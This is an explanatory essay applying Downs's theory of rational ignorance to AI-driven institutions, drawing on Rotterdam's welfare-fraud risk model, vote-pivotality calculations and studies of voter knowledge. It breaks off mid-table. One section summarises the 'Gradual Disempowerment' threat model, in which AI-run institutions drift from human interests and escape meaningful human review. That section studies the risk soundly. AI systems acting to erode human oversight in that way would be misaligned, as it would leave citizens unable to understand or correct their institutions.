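# Rational ignorance and citizens' understanding of AI-driven institutions

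## What is rational ignorance, and what is an AI-driven institution?

Rational ignorance means remaining uninformed about something because learning about it would take more time and effort than the knowledge is likely to be worth to the person. The idea belongs to public choice theory, which applies the methods of economics to voters, politicians and officials. A citizen who spends ten evenings studying pension policy loses that time and almost certainly has no effect on the policy. AI systems now shape a growing share of the decisions that citizens might study. This raises the questions of whether the argument also applies to governments, markets and services that run on AI, and whether AI assistants (systems that answer questions or do tasks for one user) weaken or strengthen it.

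### Downs's argument

The American economist Anthony Downs set out the argument in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). The book was his Stanford dissertation, published unchanged, according to *Anthony Downs (1930- )* (Grofman, 2008).

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, an article that announced his book, started from the general rule that an act is worth doing if its marginal return exceeds its marginal cost. The cost of information is mostly time, which counts even when the newspaper is free. Its return is what the person gains by deciding better. For a voter, this is the gain from having the right party in office instead of the wrong one, but the voter's knowledge brings about that gain only if their ballot decides the election. In a large electorate, the chance of this, called the pivotal probability, is so small that even a trivial cost outweighs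 the return, however much the voter stands to lose. Downs wrote of the single vote that "it is lost in a sea of other votes" (p. 246 of the book, reprinted by the economics blogger DBx, 2017).

In their economics textbook, Cowen and Tabarrok compare the voter to a student in a class of 100 where everyone receives the same grade. Hours of study that would raise an individual grade by 10 points raise the shared grade by only 0.1.

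The class as a whole would still do better if everybody studied, and Downs thought an electorate would do better if everybody became informed. A well-informed public forces governments to serve it, but everyone benefits, informed or not, so each person has a reason to leave the effort to others. He called becoming informed collectively rational but individually irrational. Governments usually solve such problems by compulsion, as with taxes for national defence. Downs saw no way to do that here, because nobody can easily measure how well informed a person is or say how much each citizen ought to know. He thought no democracy had managed more than compulsory civics lessons.

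He thought it could be rational for some citizens to be well informed, because they enjoy politics, expect a very close election, or need the knowledge to persuade other voters or to lobby. Everyone also picks up some knowledge without effort, from the car radio or from talk at work.

In *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, Martinelli (2003) distinguishes two versions of the rational ignorance hypothesis. The weak version is that individual voters put almost no effort into political information. The strong version is that elections are therefore no likelier than a coin toss to come out in the majority's interest. He shows with a model that the weak version can be true and the strong one false, provided that small amounts of information cost almost nothing. His voters do not know which of two options is better for them, and each can acquire a hint that is right with probability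 1/2 + *x*, where a larger *x* costs more. As the electorate grows, *x* shrinks towards zero, but many weak hints can still add up. The result depends on how steeply the cost rises from zero. If the marginal cost is above zero even at *x* = 0, voters in a large enough electorate acquire no information and the outcome is a coin toss. If the cost rises as the square of *x*, the better option wins about 74 per cent of the time in one worked example. If it rises as the cube, the better option's probability of winning approaches 1.

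### What rational ignorance is not

Downs used "rational" to mean efficient, not clever or coolly calculating, so rational ignorance is not a sign of stupidity. A woman who cannot name any member of her city council may know every rule of the benefit she claims, because a mistake about the benefit costs her money, while knowing more about the council would not save her from any loss.

Rational ignorance is also different from apathy. Downs wrote that political ignorance is "not a result of unpatriotic apathy", and his argument applies fully to someone who cares a great deal about the outcome, because caring raises that person's stake without changing the odds that one ballot will decide the result.

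Being misinformed is another condition, and rational ignorance does not explain it very well. In *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) call people uninformed if they hold no factual belief on a subject and misinformed if they firmly hold a wrong one. In a telephone survey of Illinois residents, they gave about 300 people a multiple-choice quiz on six basic facts about welfare. Two-thirds of those who answered were wrong about the share of welfare families who were African-American, and 90 per cent were wrong about welfare's share of the federal budget. Only 3 per cent got more than half of the six facts right. They also asked people how confident they were, because wrong answers could be guesses. But guesses should scatter in different directions, and the errors on most items were skewed against welfare.

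The errors of uninformed people may roughly cancel out across a large public, but errors that lean the same way shift public opinion as a whole. People who feel sure of a false belief also tend to resist correction. Downs's citizen lacks the relevant fact, but Kuklinski and colleagues think that people usually fill such gaps with inferences that suit their existing attitudes.

### AI-driven institutions and the Rotterdam score

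An AI-driven institution is a public body, firm or market in which AI systems make or largely shape decisions that affect people. It may be a welfare office, a company that screens job applicants with a model, or a market where programs set prices. The definition includes "largely shape" because in many such institutions a person still formally issues the decision.

Outsiders know in unusual detail how Rotterdam chose which welfare recipients to investigate. The city, the second-largest in the Netherlands, has about 30,000 welfare recipients and investigates some of them every year. From 2017 to 2021 it picked many of these people with a machine-learning model built with the help of the consultancy Accenture. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model, the city fed in 315 variables for each recipient, including age, gender, marital status, neighbourhood,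 command of Dutch, and caseworkers' own assessments, which could include comments on physical appearance. The model ran these through 500 decision trees. Each tree is a chain of up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman, that ends in a number, and each new tree corrects for the errors of the trees before it. The model added up these numbers and rescaled the total to give a risk score between 0 and 1. The city had fitted the trees to the files of people it had investigated earlier, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as cheating.

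Officials ranked the recipients by score, and investigators examined an average of 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year. They checked some people's bank statements and visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Some people lost part or all of their benefit because of small errors.

The model itself did not take away anyone's benefits. The city government, the Gemeente Rotterdam, said that the algorithm estimates the risk of fraud and does not detect fraud, according to a statement that a minister relayed to the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2021). The city also described it as one of several ways of choosing people for re-examination. But the score largely determined who was investigated, which is enough to meet the definition. Retellings can easily confuse scoring people with denying them benefits. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn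 Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes an algorithm that the city used to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people, but the account from Lighthouse Reports supports roughly 1,000 investigations a year, only some of which led to a denial of benefits.

Rotterdam has stopped using this model, but Dutch cities still use algorithms. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025) found that Utrecht uses various algorithms, as other governments do, and that its staff do not always follow the city's rules for them.

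### What a citizen might understand

"Understanding" the Rotterdam score could mean knowing that it exists, how it is produced, or what it does to the city's welfare recipients as a group. The Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office, lists public worries that match these meanings fairly closely: that government uses algorithms without telling anyone, that it cannot explain how it reached a decision, and that whole groups may suffer discrimination. It adds that simple algorithms can matter to people as much as complicated ones.

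Few of the people under investigation realised that a score had put them there. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED reported that external auditors found citizens had no way to tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. Downs's account of rational ignorance doesn't fit this case well, because a person who has never heard of the score can't have decided that learning about it wasn't worth the effort. This is called radical ignorance, where people don't choose to stay ignorant because they don't know there is anything to learn.

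People who know only that the system exists can already influence some decisions. A recipient can ask whether the score played a part in her own case and demand reasons, and a voter can ask the council whether the city should score people at all. In April 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published a critical report, *gekleurde technologie* (2021). Within days a trade union and a civil-rights group wrote to ask the council to halt the profiling until somebody had established whether it could be lawful (FNV en Platform Burgerrechten, 2021). They relied on the audit office's conclusions, a year and a half before the city agreed to give journalists the model.

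A citizen who knows how the system reaches a decision can dispute which facts the city may use, how much weight a caseworker's impression should carry, and whether an individual score rests on an error. In Rotterdam, the contentious input was language. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights holds that selecting people as high-risk by language is indirect discrimination by origin, and the Rotterdam auditors named fluency in Dutch as a variable that could lead to unwanted discrimination. A citizen can raise this kind of objection with only the list of inputs, without following the model's 500 decision trees. The auditors also found that civil servants were settling such matters by themselves, and a paper of the Gemeente Rotterdam records their advice that politicians should decide which values come first and which risks are unacceptable. Voters have some influence over politicians but very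 little over the staff who build a model.

Whether to keep, repair or scrap such a system depends on whom it selects and how often it is right, which no recipient could work out from her own file. Lighthouse Reports tested the model by experiment. To measure the effect of gender, for instance, the journalists made two copies of the city's data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and compared the scores. Women scored higher, as did parents, young people, people short of money and people with a history of substance abuse. In its own evaluation, the city rated the model 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If this refers to problems found per investigation, and random checks would find a problem in 20 files out of 100, the model's list would yield 30, and the other 70 people would have come under suspicion for nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist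 who examined the model's error curve, called it "essentially random guessing".

This knowledge was the hardest to get. It took the journalists nearly two years of requests and negotiation, and they got the training data only because the city had accidentally left it in the code of a web page. Rotterdam was the only one of the dozens of cities they contacted that gave them such access. Even then, they could not say whether the groups with higher scores committed more fraud, because they lacked accuracy figures for each group and the training data did not represent all recipients. The decisions this knowledge could inform are also large. Rotterdam's council has a say each year in the number of re-examinations, so a voter who knew the total effect could press for fewer of them as well as for a better model.

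The city put the model on hold in 2021. It told Lighthouse Reports that internal assessments had found bias it could not remove, while the WIRED story gives the external auditors' findings as the reason. Both may well have contributed to the decision. The city executive accepted the audit office's recommendations, and in 2022 the council adopted rules for algorithms, which the Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) has since set out to revise.

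### Why the question has gained weight

Rotterdam's model was small by present standards, and people could analyse it with ordinary methods once they had the files. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this may not remain possible. They start from the claim that governments and markets have served people tolerably well in part because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because these systems could not run without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If AI takes over the work, governments and markets depend less on people and are under less pressure to serve them.

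One step in this argument is that citizens might find AI-driven government increasingly hard to understand or criticise. People can question a human official, but an AI system's decision process might be too complex for meaningful human review, and any review might depend on still more AI. In the extreme case, AI systems would draft and interpret laws in a form suited to machines, and people would need an AI's help to understand the laws they lived under. This could happen without any system malfunctioning. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can drift away from human interests even while every AI system successfully pursues its assigned local goals.

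Kulveit and colleagues present this as a possible future. Their argument rests on incentives and on historical parallels, such as oil states that need little from their taxpayers and are less accountable to them. The Rotterdam case supports the argument only in part. It shows that outsiders can remain uninformed for years, but the Rotterdam system worked badly, whereas the scenario concerns systems that work well. In Downs's framework, Kulveit and colleagues expect understanding to take more effort, when its benefit to the individual was already close to zero.

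AI assistants might make learning easier again. An assistant that can explain a benefit decision or an audit report in a minute removes most of the time learning took, and by Downs's rule people should then learn more. Halving the time and effort would probably not be enough, because the benefit of learning is so small. They would have to fall almost to zero, which is roughly the condition under which the voters in Martinelli's model choose well.

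AI assistants could instead reduce the benefit of learning about institutions, because someone who can ask an assistant any question when it comes up gains less from already knowing the answer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar effect in working life, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. When people expect machines to take over a task, they and their employers have less reason to invest in the human skill. If citizens reason the same way about public affairs, assistants that make institutions easier to understand also give citizens less reason to try.

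## Why does an individual citizen gain so little from understanding?

Downs's argument fits into a short calculation. Suppose a voter is wondering whether to study some public question before an election. The study benefits this person only if it corrects a vote that would have gone to the wrong side, and only if that vote then decides the election. The expected gain is therefore

*p* × *q* × *B*

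where *p* is the pivotal probability, *q* is the chance that studying corrects the vote, and *B* is the stake, meaning how much better off the voter would be under the right outcome than under the wrong one. In narrowly economic terms, studying is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *B* is greater than *C*, the cost of the time and effort.

Most of the debate is about *p*, but *q* also matters. A voter who would have chosen the right side anyway gains nothing from study, and neither does one who studies and still chooses the wrong side. For a committed party supporter, *q* may be close to zero. Study can also mislead a voter who would have chosen correctly, so *q* should be the chance of a correction minus the chance of a new mistake.

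### The calculation with numbers

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated *p* for the 2008 US presidential election, using state-by-state forecasts from a week before the vote. For the average American voter, it was about 1 in 60 million.

Suppose the better candidate's policies would be worth $10,000 to this voter, and 20 hours of study would have a 10 per cent chance of correcting the vote. The expected gain is 1/60,000,000 × 0.1 × $10,000, or less than two thousandths of a cent. If the voter values time at $25 an hour, the study costs $500, about 30 million times the expected gain.

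These values of *q* and *B* are only illustrative, but much larger ones would hardly change the result. Even if study were certain to correct the vote and the stake were $100,000, the expected gain would be under a fifth of a cent. With *q* at 0.1 and a stake of $10,000, the voter could justify studying for about two thousandths of a second. At that *q*, the stake would have to be $300 billion for the study to break even.

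Study is worthwhile for a private choice with the same numbers. Suppose a woman is choosing between two mortgages, one of which would cost her $10,000 more. Her *p* is 1, because she gets whichever mortgage she picks. Twenty hours of study with a 10 per cent chance of correcting her choice are worth $1,000 to her on average and cost $500. She also keeps the whole benefit, whereas almost all the benefit of a voter's study goes to other people.

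Knowledge about an AI-driven institution can help a citizen both in her own dealings with it and as a voter. A benefit claimant who asks officials to correct an error in her file has a far better chance of success than 1 in 60 million, but knowing how a risk model treats claimants in general is useful to her mainly as a voter. So it can be worth her while to understand her own case but not the system that decided it.

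### How likely is one vote to decide an election?

In a US presidential election, one vote decides the result if the electoral college outcome depends on the voter's state and the vote in that state would otherwise be tied. Gelman and colleagues estimated the chance of this by multiplying the probability that a state would be necessary for an electoral college win by the probability of a tie there if it were. The chance was roughly 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

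A forecaster who publishes as pakremp repeated the calculation for 2016 using election-day forecasts and found that a voter's chance of deciding the presidency varied widely between states. California's electoral votes were critical in 61 per cent of the simulated elections, but a tie there was so unlikely that a voter had only a 1 in 7 billion chance. New Hampshire's few electoral votes were critical in only 4 per cent of the simulations, yet a voter there had a chance of about 1 in 1 million.

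The estimates also depend on what the forecaster knows at the time. *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (Neyman, 2024) put the chance that one vote in Pennsylvania would decide the election at about 1 in 3 million. A week before the election, a reader separately estimated it at 1 in 874,000. The reader modelled each candidate's total in Pennsylvania as a bell curve, which gave a 1 in 306,000 chance of an exact tie, and multiplied that by a 35 per cent chance that the state would decide the presidency. Neyman replied that by then his own estimate was also about 1 in 1 million, because the race had stayed close and Pennsylvania was still the state most likely to decide it.

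Nobody knows precisely how much support each candidate has before an election. If a forecaster allows for a realistic range of results in a close race, each exact result in that range, including a tie, has a probability of roughly one divided by the number of voters. Some people put *p* far lower, at figures such as 10⁻⁹⁰, which can result from treating the level of support as certain. For example, an exact tie has about that probability if a million voters each independently pick the leading candidate with probability 0.51.

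The philosopher Toby Ord has turned this into a lower bound on *p*. Gelman (2024) discusses it with approval in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*. Ord assumes that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak and that whoever gets more votes wins, with no electoral college. Then *p* is at least 2*u*/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters and *u* is the underdog's chance of winning. In a mayoral election with 100,000 voters and an underdog with a 25 per cent chance, *p* is at least 1 in 200,000. With *q* and *B* as before, the expected gain from 20 hours of study is at least half a cent. The bound guarantees little when one side is almost certain to win. Gelman expected 15 to 20 million Californians to vote in 2024 and thought the chance of a tie there was much less than 1 in 20 million.

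Recounts are usually said to spread out the influence of a single vote without removing it. One more ballot slightly improves a candidate's chances at each of several hundred possible margins, instead of deciding the election at exactly one, and these improvements add up to roughly the same probability as without recounts. This argument responds to the objection that no single vote can ever decide a large election because a very close result leads to a recount. A reader of Gelman's post recalls the 2008 Senate race in Minnesota, where Al Franken trailed by 215 votes after the first count and won by 312, out of about 2.8 million, after months of recounting and litigation.

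A more serious objection is that votes can have effects without deciding who wins. Someone who replied to Neyman pointed out that parties look at the margin of victory when they choose their next candidates and platforms, so every vote almost certainly has a tiny influence. This seems right, and *p* doesn't include it. But the effect is very hard to measure, and each voter still contributes only one vote to a margin of many thousands.

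### Voters who care about everyone

So far *B* has included only the voter's own benefit, but Gelman argues that a rational voter need not be selfish. In *Voting as a Rational Choice*, he, Edlin and Kaplan argue that someone who cares about other people can have good reason to vote when the stakes are high and the race looks close. In a larger electorate *p* is smaller, but more people benefit from the right result, and the two changes roughly cancel out.

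A voter might expect the better candidate to be worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans and value each of those gains as much as a personal one. *B* would then be $30 billion. With *p* at 1 in 60 million and *q* at 0.1, the expected gain from study is $50. That is 3 million times what the self-interested voter could expect, but only a tenth of the $500 cost.

The average hides a lot of variation, however. This table applies the same assumptions to the estimates above:

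| Voter | *p* | Expected gain, own stake of $10,000 | Expected gain, $100 for each of 300 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, 2016 (pakremp) | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 cents | $3,000 |
| Pennsylvania, 2024 (Neyman) | 1 in 3 million | 0.03 cents | $1,000 |
| Colorado, 2008 (Gelman and colleagues) | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 cents | $300 |
| US average, 2008 (Gelman and colleagues) | 1 in 60 million | 0.002 cents | $50 |
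| California, 2016 (pakremp) | 1 in 7 billion | 0.00001 cents | 43 cents |
| Oklahoma, 2016 (pakremp) | 1 in 30 billion | 0.000003 cents | 10 cents |

A fully altruistic voter in New Hampshire or Pennsylvania should therefore have spent the 20 hours, but one in Oklahoma should not have. Self-interest would not have justified the time for any voter in the table.

Altruism justifies voting more easily than it justifies studying. At the average *p*, a voter who already knows which candidate is better can expect to do $500 worth of good by voting, which may take only an hour. Studying for 20 hours only makes a correct vote more likely. Even if the voter would otherwise have guessed, and studying guaranteed the right answer, *q* would be only 0.5, because half of all guesses are right anyway, and the expected gain would be $250.

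The altruistic calculation also depends on how people's interests align. Multiplying $100 by 300 million makes sense only if the same result is better for everyone, or if $100 is the average gain after subtracting losses. If 160 million people gain $100 each and 140 million lose $100 each, the net benefit is $2 billion rather than $30 billion, and the expected gain from study falls from $50 to about $3. Many questions about AI-driven institutions involve such conflicts. A stricter fraud model might save taxpayers money while exposing more honest claimants to investigation, and a voter has to decide how to weigh one against the other before there is a single right vote to discover. Voters may also care less about strangers than about themselves. If a voter gives a stranger's dollar a tenth of the weight of their own, the expected gain falls from $50 to about $5.

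One commenter on Gelman's post rejected this reasoning. The commenter argued that voting must be rational because rational people would be worse off if they all stayed home, just as two prisoners should stay silent if both would do better that way. Gelman answered that people have different stakes and values and can reasonably make different decisions. They seem to disagree mostly about which question to ask. Downs had already granted that voters would gain if all of them became informed, and the commenter's argument doesn't show that a single voter loses much by not bothering.

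People might still study because they feel they ought to. Feddersen and Sandroni (2006), in *Ethical Voters and Costly Information Acquisition*, use a model of ethical voters to explain why anyone acquires costly information. A sense of duty doesn't raise *p*, but it gives the voter a reason to study that doesn't depend on *p*.

### Information that arrives for free

People pick up some political knowledge while working, buying things, claiming benefits or being entertained. The extra cost of this by-product information is close to zero, since they would have done these things anyway, and even a gain of a thousandth of a cent might exceed it. Downs didn't think this was enough to make voters well informed, because people may be unwilling to take in even free information. Someone can hear a news item on the car radio without effort, but still has to make an effort to follow and remember it.

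What people learn also depends on what they are doing when they learn it. Matějka and Tabellini (2021), in *Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters*, describe a model of trade policy by Ponzetto in which workers learn how tariffs protect jobs in their own industry but remain less informed about what tariffs cost them as shoppers. This creates a political bias against free trade without anyone trying to mislead voters. They also cite surveys from the presidential campaign between George Bush and Bill Clinton, in which 85 per cent of people knew that Bush had a dog called Millie but only 15 per cent knew that both candidates supported the death penalty. Larcinese notes in *Redistribution with Rationally Informed Voters* that political information can be enjoyable in itself, much like sports news. However, the facts people enjoy most usually aren't the ones that would correct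 a vote.

The supply of by-product information has probably shrunk as well. Matějka and Tabellini argue that when most people relied on newspapers and network television, they couldn't avoid some general news while looking for entertainment. Now people mostly see what they search for.

People who run AI-driven institutions probably get more by-product information about them than the people those institutions affect. A caseworker who sees risk scores every day will learn something about what raises them, while few of the people under investigation in Rotterdam realised they had been scored.

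### When a little learning by many people is enough

In Martinelli's model, voters who each know little can still make a good collective decision if the first bit of information takes almost no effort to get. Each voter keeps learning until the effort of learning slightly more equals *p*, the chance that their vote decides the outcome, times the gain from the right result. Because *p* is never zero, every voter learns something.

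Martinelli works this out for electorates of different sizes. When the cost of a hint rises as the cube of its quality, each voter in an electorate of 101 has a 58 per cent chance of being right, and the majority is wrong 4.7 per cent of the time. With 1,001 voters, each has only a 53 per cent chance of being right, but the majority is wrong just 2 per cent of the time. When the cost rises as the square, the majority is wrong about as often with 1,001 voters as with 101.

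The cube case works because chance errors partly cancel out. If each voter leans slightly towards the right option, its expected lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the random variation around that lead grows only with the square root of that number. The right option is therefore likely to win as long as each voter's lean doesn't shrink too fast as the electorate grows. Such slight leans also make elections very close, which keeps *p* high enough for voters to keep learning a little.

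The result could fail if real voters treat *p* as zero, which would be a very small mistake. They would then learn nothing, and the outcome would be a coin toss. By-product information, which voters get without effort, removes this problem. Martinelli shows that if every voter gets enough of it to be right slightly more than half the time, the majority's chance of choosing correctly approaches 1 as the electorate grows, even if no one studies.

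This depends on voters making their mistakes independently. In Martinelli's model each voter receives a separate hint, and he says the analysis would change if people shared sources or talked to each other before voting. If a million people hear the same misleading broadcast, or ask the same AI assistant, their errors will lean the same way, as most of the errors in the Illinois welfare survey did. In the model, the voters who matter also all want the same thing once they know the facts, as in the altruistic calculation. Even when the majority does fairly well, as in the square case, each voter learns less than would be best for the group.

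### Attention goes to issues with high personal stakes

Voters who learn only a little must still choose what to learn about. Matějka and Tabellini study this with the theory of rational inattention, which treats attention as scarce even when the information itself is free. Their voters decide how closely to watch each policy of each candidate. A voter's attention to a policy runs from 0, for someone who learns nothing about it, to 1, for someone who knows exactly what the candidate proposes. In the basic version of the model, the best level of attention is

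1 − λ / (*u*² × σ²)

where λ is the cost of paying attention, *u* is how much a small change in the policy affects the voter, and σ² is how uncertain the voter is about the policy to begin with. If the formula gives less than the minimum that everyone absorbs involuntarily, the voter stays at that minimum. Because *u* is squared, stakes matter a great deal. A voter whose attention to a policy is 0.5 would raise it to 0.875 if the stakes doubled.

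People with extreme views pay more attention because the expected policy is far from what they want, and each further step away hurts them more than the last. Small groups pay more attention for a similar reason, since candidates lose little by neglecting them. Candidates respond to voters who pay attention, so extreme voters and small groups get more influence than they would if everyone were fully informed. Matějka and Tabellini show that Americans with more extreme policy views report paying more attention to politics. That fits the model, although following politics closely might also make people's views more extreme.

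In the model, voters expect candidates to set a general public good at about the right level, because nobody is fighting over it, so they pay it little attention. They watch the taxes and transfers aimed at their own group much more closely. Candidates therefore win few votes by improving the public good, and it ends up underfunded. General standards for the accuracy of government algorithms look like this kind of public good, since they would help nearly everyone a little. A group would pay far more attention to a proposal to cut its own benefits by algorithm.

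None of this explains why voters pay attention at all. Matějka and Tabellini assume that people choose how much to learn as if their own vote would decide the election, because they want to cast a meaningful vote. They note that if voters instead expected to be decisive with some fixed probability, this would be equivalent to dividing the cost of attention by that probability. At 1 in 60 million, the cost would be 60 million times higher, and almost every voter would give almost every issue the minimum attention. The model is best read as an account of how people divide the attention they have decided to give.

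### What AI-driven institutions change

Matějka and Tabellini don't discuss AI, and neither does Martinelli, but AI-driven institutions plausibly affect several terms in these calculations.

Citizens now have more systems to follow. A city resident may be subject to algorithms at the welfare office, the tax authority, an insurer and an employer. If each takes 20 hours to understand, understanding ten would cost $5,000 of the resident's time, and the resident would still have only one vote in which to use the knowledge. The real cost would probably be lower, since someone who understands one risk score will understand the next one faster. But elections also bundle these systems with housing, schools and everything else. Learning that one algorithm is unfair will rarely change a vote, so *q* is likely to be small for any single system.

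Knowledge of a system also becomes outdated. Rotterdam used its fraud model from 2017 to 2021, so a resident who had mastered it by the end would have understood a model the city no longer used. Laws change too, but an office can retrain a model without a public debate that would alert people to the change. In terms of rational inattention, an update makes old knowledge less useful, so staying informed takes more effort, but it also makes people more uncertain, so learning about the system again becomes more valuable. The second effect occurs only if people know about the update.

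The effects of an AI system are often hard to trace to a particular decision. Suppose a voter learns that a city investigates too many honest claimants. The cause might be the training data, the variables the developers chose, or the number of investigations the council ordered, and the voter still has to work out which party would fix it. This difficulty lowers *q*. People may also underestimate their own stake if they can't see how a system has harmed them. Research on taxes suggests that visibility matters. Matějka and Tabellini cite one study in which drivers responded less to toll increases when they paid electronically than in cash, and another that found higher property taxes where owners had more trouble finding out what they were paying. If an AI system's harms are similarly hard to notice, officials will probably be under less pressure to reduce them.

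People have no vote on a private firm's system, but they can take their business elsewhere. A customer who learns that an insurer's pricing model puts her at a disadvantage can switch without needing anyone else to agree. She therefore has more reason to learn about a firm than about a government, unless every insurer uses much the same model and she has no better option.

AI can also increase the benefit of getting policy right, because one model may handle cases that hundreds of officials used to decide separately, and a single error can then affect everyone the model scores. The increase is larger for a voter who counts the effects on other people. It makes little difference to a self-interested voter, because *p* does not change. Cheaper learning also makes little difference to the self-interested voter. If an AI assistant cut the 20 hours of learning to one minute, the cost at $25 an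 hour would fall from $500 to about 42 cents. The average altruistic voter, whose expected gain is $50, should then spend the minute. For the self-interested voter, the minute would still cost about 25,000 times its expected return.

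## Do people stay uninformed because learning does not pay?

Surveys have found for decades that most people know little about politics. In *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, Somin analysed 31 knowledge questions from a large survey of American voters in 2000. The average respondent answered 14.4 of them correctly, about six more than random guessing would produce.

Downs's argument predicts that people will stay uninformed, but so do several others. People might know little because politics bores them, because it is difficult, or because they don't know there is anything to learn. If someone would ignore politics even if their vote were certain to decide the election, the low chance of casting a deciding vote doesn't explain their ignorance. Downs's explanation differs from the others because it predicts that people will learn more when their influence, their stake or some reward for knowing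 rises, and when learning takes less effort.

The historical record is a poor test of whether incentives keep people uninformed. Somin reports that Americans' political knowledge has risen very slightly, if at all, since the late 1930s, although people have far more schooling and information has become much easier to get. He also found widespread ignorance in the very close election of 2000. These findings don't refute the incentive explanation, because a self-interested voter would not find learning worthwhile even if it took a thousandth of the time and effort. But they can't do much to confirm it either, since low knowledge fits the theory whether information is easy or hard to get. Comparisons between people with different incentives are more useful.

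### Newspaper readers in close races

Larcinese (2007), in *The Instrumental Voter Goes to the Newsagent*, made such a comparison with data from the 1997 British general election. Each constituency elects one member of parliament, so a vote is much likelier to matter in a closely fought seat than in a safe one. In his model, a person's total gain from political information is

*E* + λ × *V*

where *V* is the value of casting a better-informed vote, which rises with the pivotal probability *p*, and *E* covers every other reason for wanting information, such as duty, enjoyment or its use in private decisions. If λ is zero, people may still read a great deal about politics, but they won't read more because the race is close.

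Larcinese measured the closeness of a seat as 1 − (*W* − *R*)/(*W* + *R*), where *W* and *R* are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. A seat won by 45 per cent to 35 scores 0.875, and one won by 60 to 20 scores 0.5. He combined these scores with a survey of 2,807 people, 13 per cent of whom regularly read a quality newspaper. After he allowed for education, income, age and other differences, people in closer seats were more likely to read one regularly. His estimate implies a gap of roughly 4 percentage points between these two seats. Readership of local newspapers was also higher in close seats.

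However, these are the results of the 1997 election itself, which nobody could have known while deciding what to read during the campaign. Larcinese uses them as a stand-in for what voters expected. When he used the 1992 results instead, the effect on quality newspapers disappeared. He points out that 1992 was a poor guide, because people expected a large swing against the ruling Conservatives, which made some of their apparently safe seats competitive and Labour's seats safer. He therefore also looked at seats that the Conservatives had held by 10 per cent or less, where everyone could expect a real contest. The *Guardian* mentioned these seats and their candidates considerably more often than others in the last 30 days of the campaign. But people who lived in them were no more likely to read a quality or a local newspaper, so journalists seem to have responded to the expected contests more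 clearly than voters did.

The chance that one vote decides the result, *p*, falls as the number of voters grows, so the size of the electorate provides another check. The constituencies ranged from about 23,000 voters to about 102,000. If the races were equally close, a vote in the largest would be less than a quarter as likely to decide the result as one in the smallest. Larcinese found no sign that people in larger constituencies read fewer quality newspapers. This is one reason his evidence supports the incentive explanation only weakly. Another is that regular readership of a national newspaper is a rough measure of what someone learns about a local race.

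### Citizens with a more direct say

Benz and Stutzer (2002), in *Are Voters Better Informed When They Have a Larger Say in Politics?*, compared people who could vote on particular issues with people who could only elect representatives. They used a 1996 survey in which about 65,000 people in the European Union's 15 member countries were asked ten factual questions about the EU, such as how many member states it had and what name had been chosen for the new currency. Six of the countries had held referendums on the EU between 1992 and 1994. People there answered an average of 3.82 questions correctly, compared with 3.21 in the other nine.

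Once Benz and Stutzer adjusted for income, education and other personal differences, the gap in knowledge between people in countries with and without a referendum was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance, unless they also adjusted for Belgium and Luxembourg, where most EU institutions are based. Austrians, Finns, Swedes and Danes, who had voted in 1993 or 1994, knew more than people in countries without a referendum, but the French and the Irish, who had last voted in 1992, did not. Benz and Stutzer think the knowledge fades when referendums are rare. In separate surveys between 1992 and 1997, people usually said they felt better informed after a referendum in their country, though not in France.

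Their second test used Switzerland, whose 26 cantons give citizens very different rights to launch initiatives and force referendums. Benz and Stutzer scored these rights from 1 to 6, with Geneva lowest at 1.75 and Basel-Landschaft highest at 5.69. In a survey after the 1995 national election, people in cantons with stronger rights did better on three questions about Swiss politics. Going from Geneva's level of rights to Basel-Landschaft's was associated with an increase of about 7.5 percentage points in a person's chance of scoring one point higher. That is about the same as the difference between people with only compulsory schooling and those who had gone on to a diploma school.

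The Swiss result is fragile, however. Cantons with weaker rights are more often French- or Italian-speaking, and controlling for language cut the estimated effect roughly in half. In a smaller survey after the next election, the effect disappeared. Benz and Stutzer suggest this was because the president at the time, Adolf Ogi, was so popular that unusually many people could name him, wherever they lived. They may be right, but the effect is probably not very large if one popular politician could hide it.

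Even a solid result would not show that people had responded to *p*, because a single vote is almost as unlikely to decide a national referendum as a national election. Benz and Stutzer's explanation is that campaigners have to explain the issue, which puts more information in front of everyone, and that people talk about it. Someone who knows nothing about a question that everybody is discussing gets left out or looks foolish, so each person has a social incentive to learn, whatever the result of the vote. The Swiss data gave little support to this idea. People in cantons with stronger rights did discuss the election more, but the difference almost disappeared when Benz and Stutzer controlled for language.

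Voters can also know less about each proposition when they have more of them to decide. Stutzer, Baltensperger and Meier (2019), in *Overstrained citizens?*, used Swiss data on more than 3,500 ballot propositions and found that voters knew most about the content of federal propositions when no others were on the ballot. They knew less when they also had to consider many cantonal propositions, as one would expect if attention is scarce. This matters for any proposal to let citizens vote separately on each algorithm their city uses.

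### Buying information in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can set the cost of information and the group size, and they know what a rational player should do. In *The curse of uninformed voting* (Großer and Seebauer, 2013), groups of three or seven participants chose between two options by majority vote. One option was better for everybody, but nobody knew which. Before the vote, each participant could pay for a private hint that was more likely to be right than wrong. In some groups everyone had to vote, while in others people could abstain.

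Whether a hint is worth buying depends on what the other members do. Suppose that the group has three members and that each hint is right 75 per cent of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration. The table gives the group's chance of choosing correctly if informed members follow their hints and a coin toss breaks ties.

| Members who buy a hint | Uninformed members abstain | Uninformed members must vote, and guess |
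|---|---|---|
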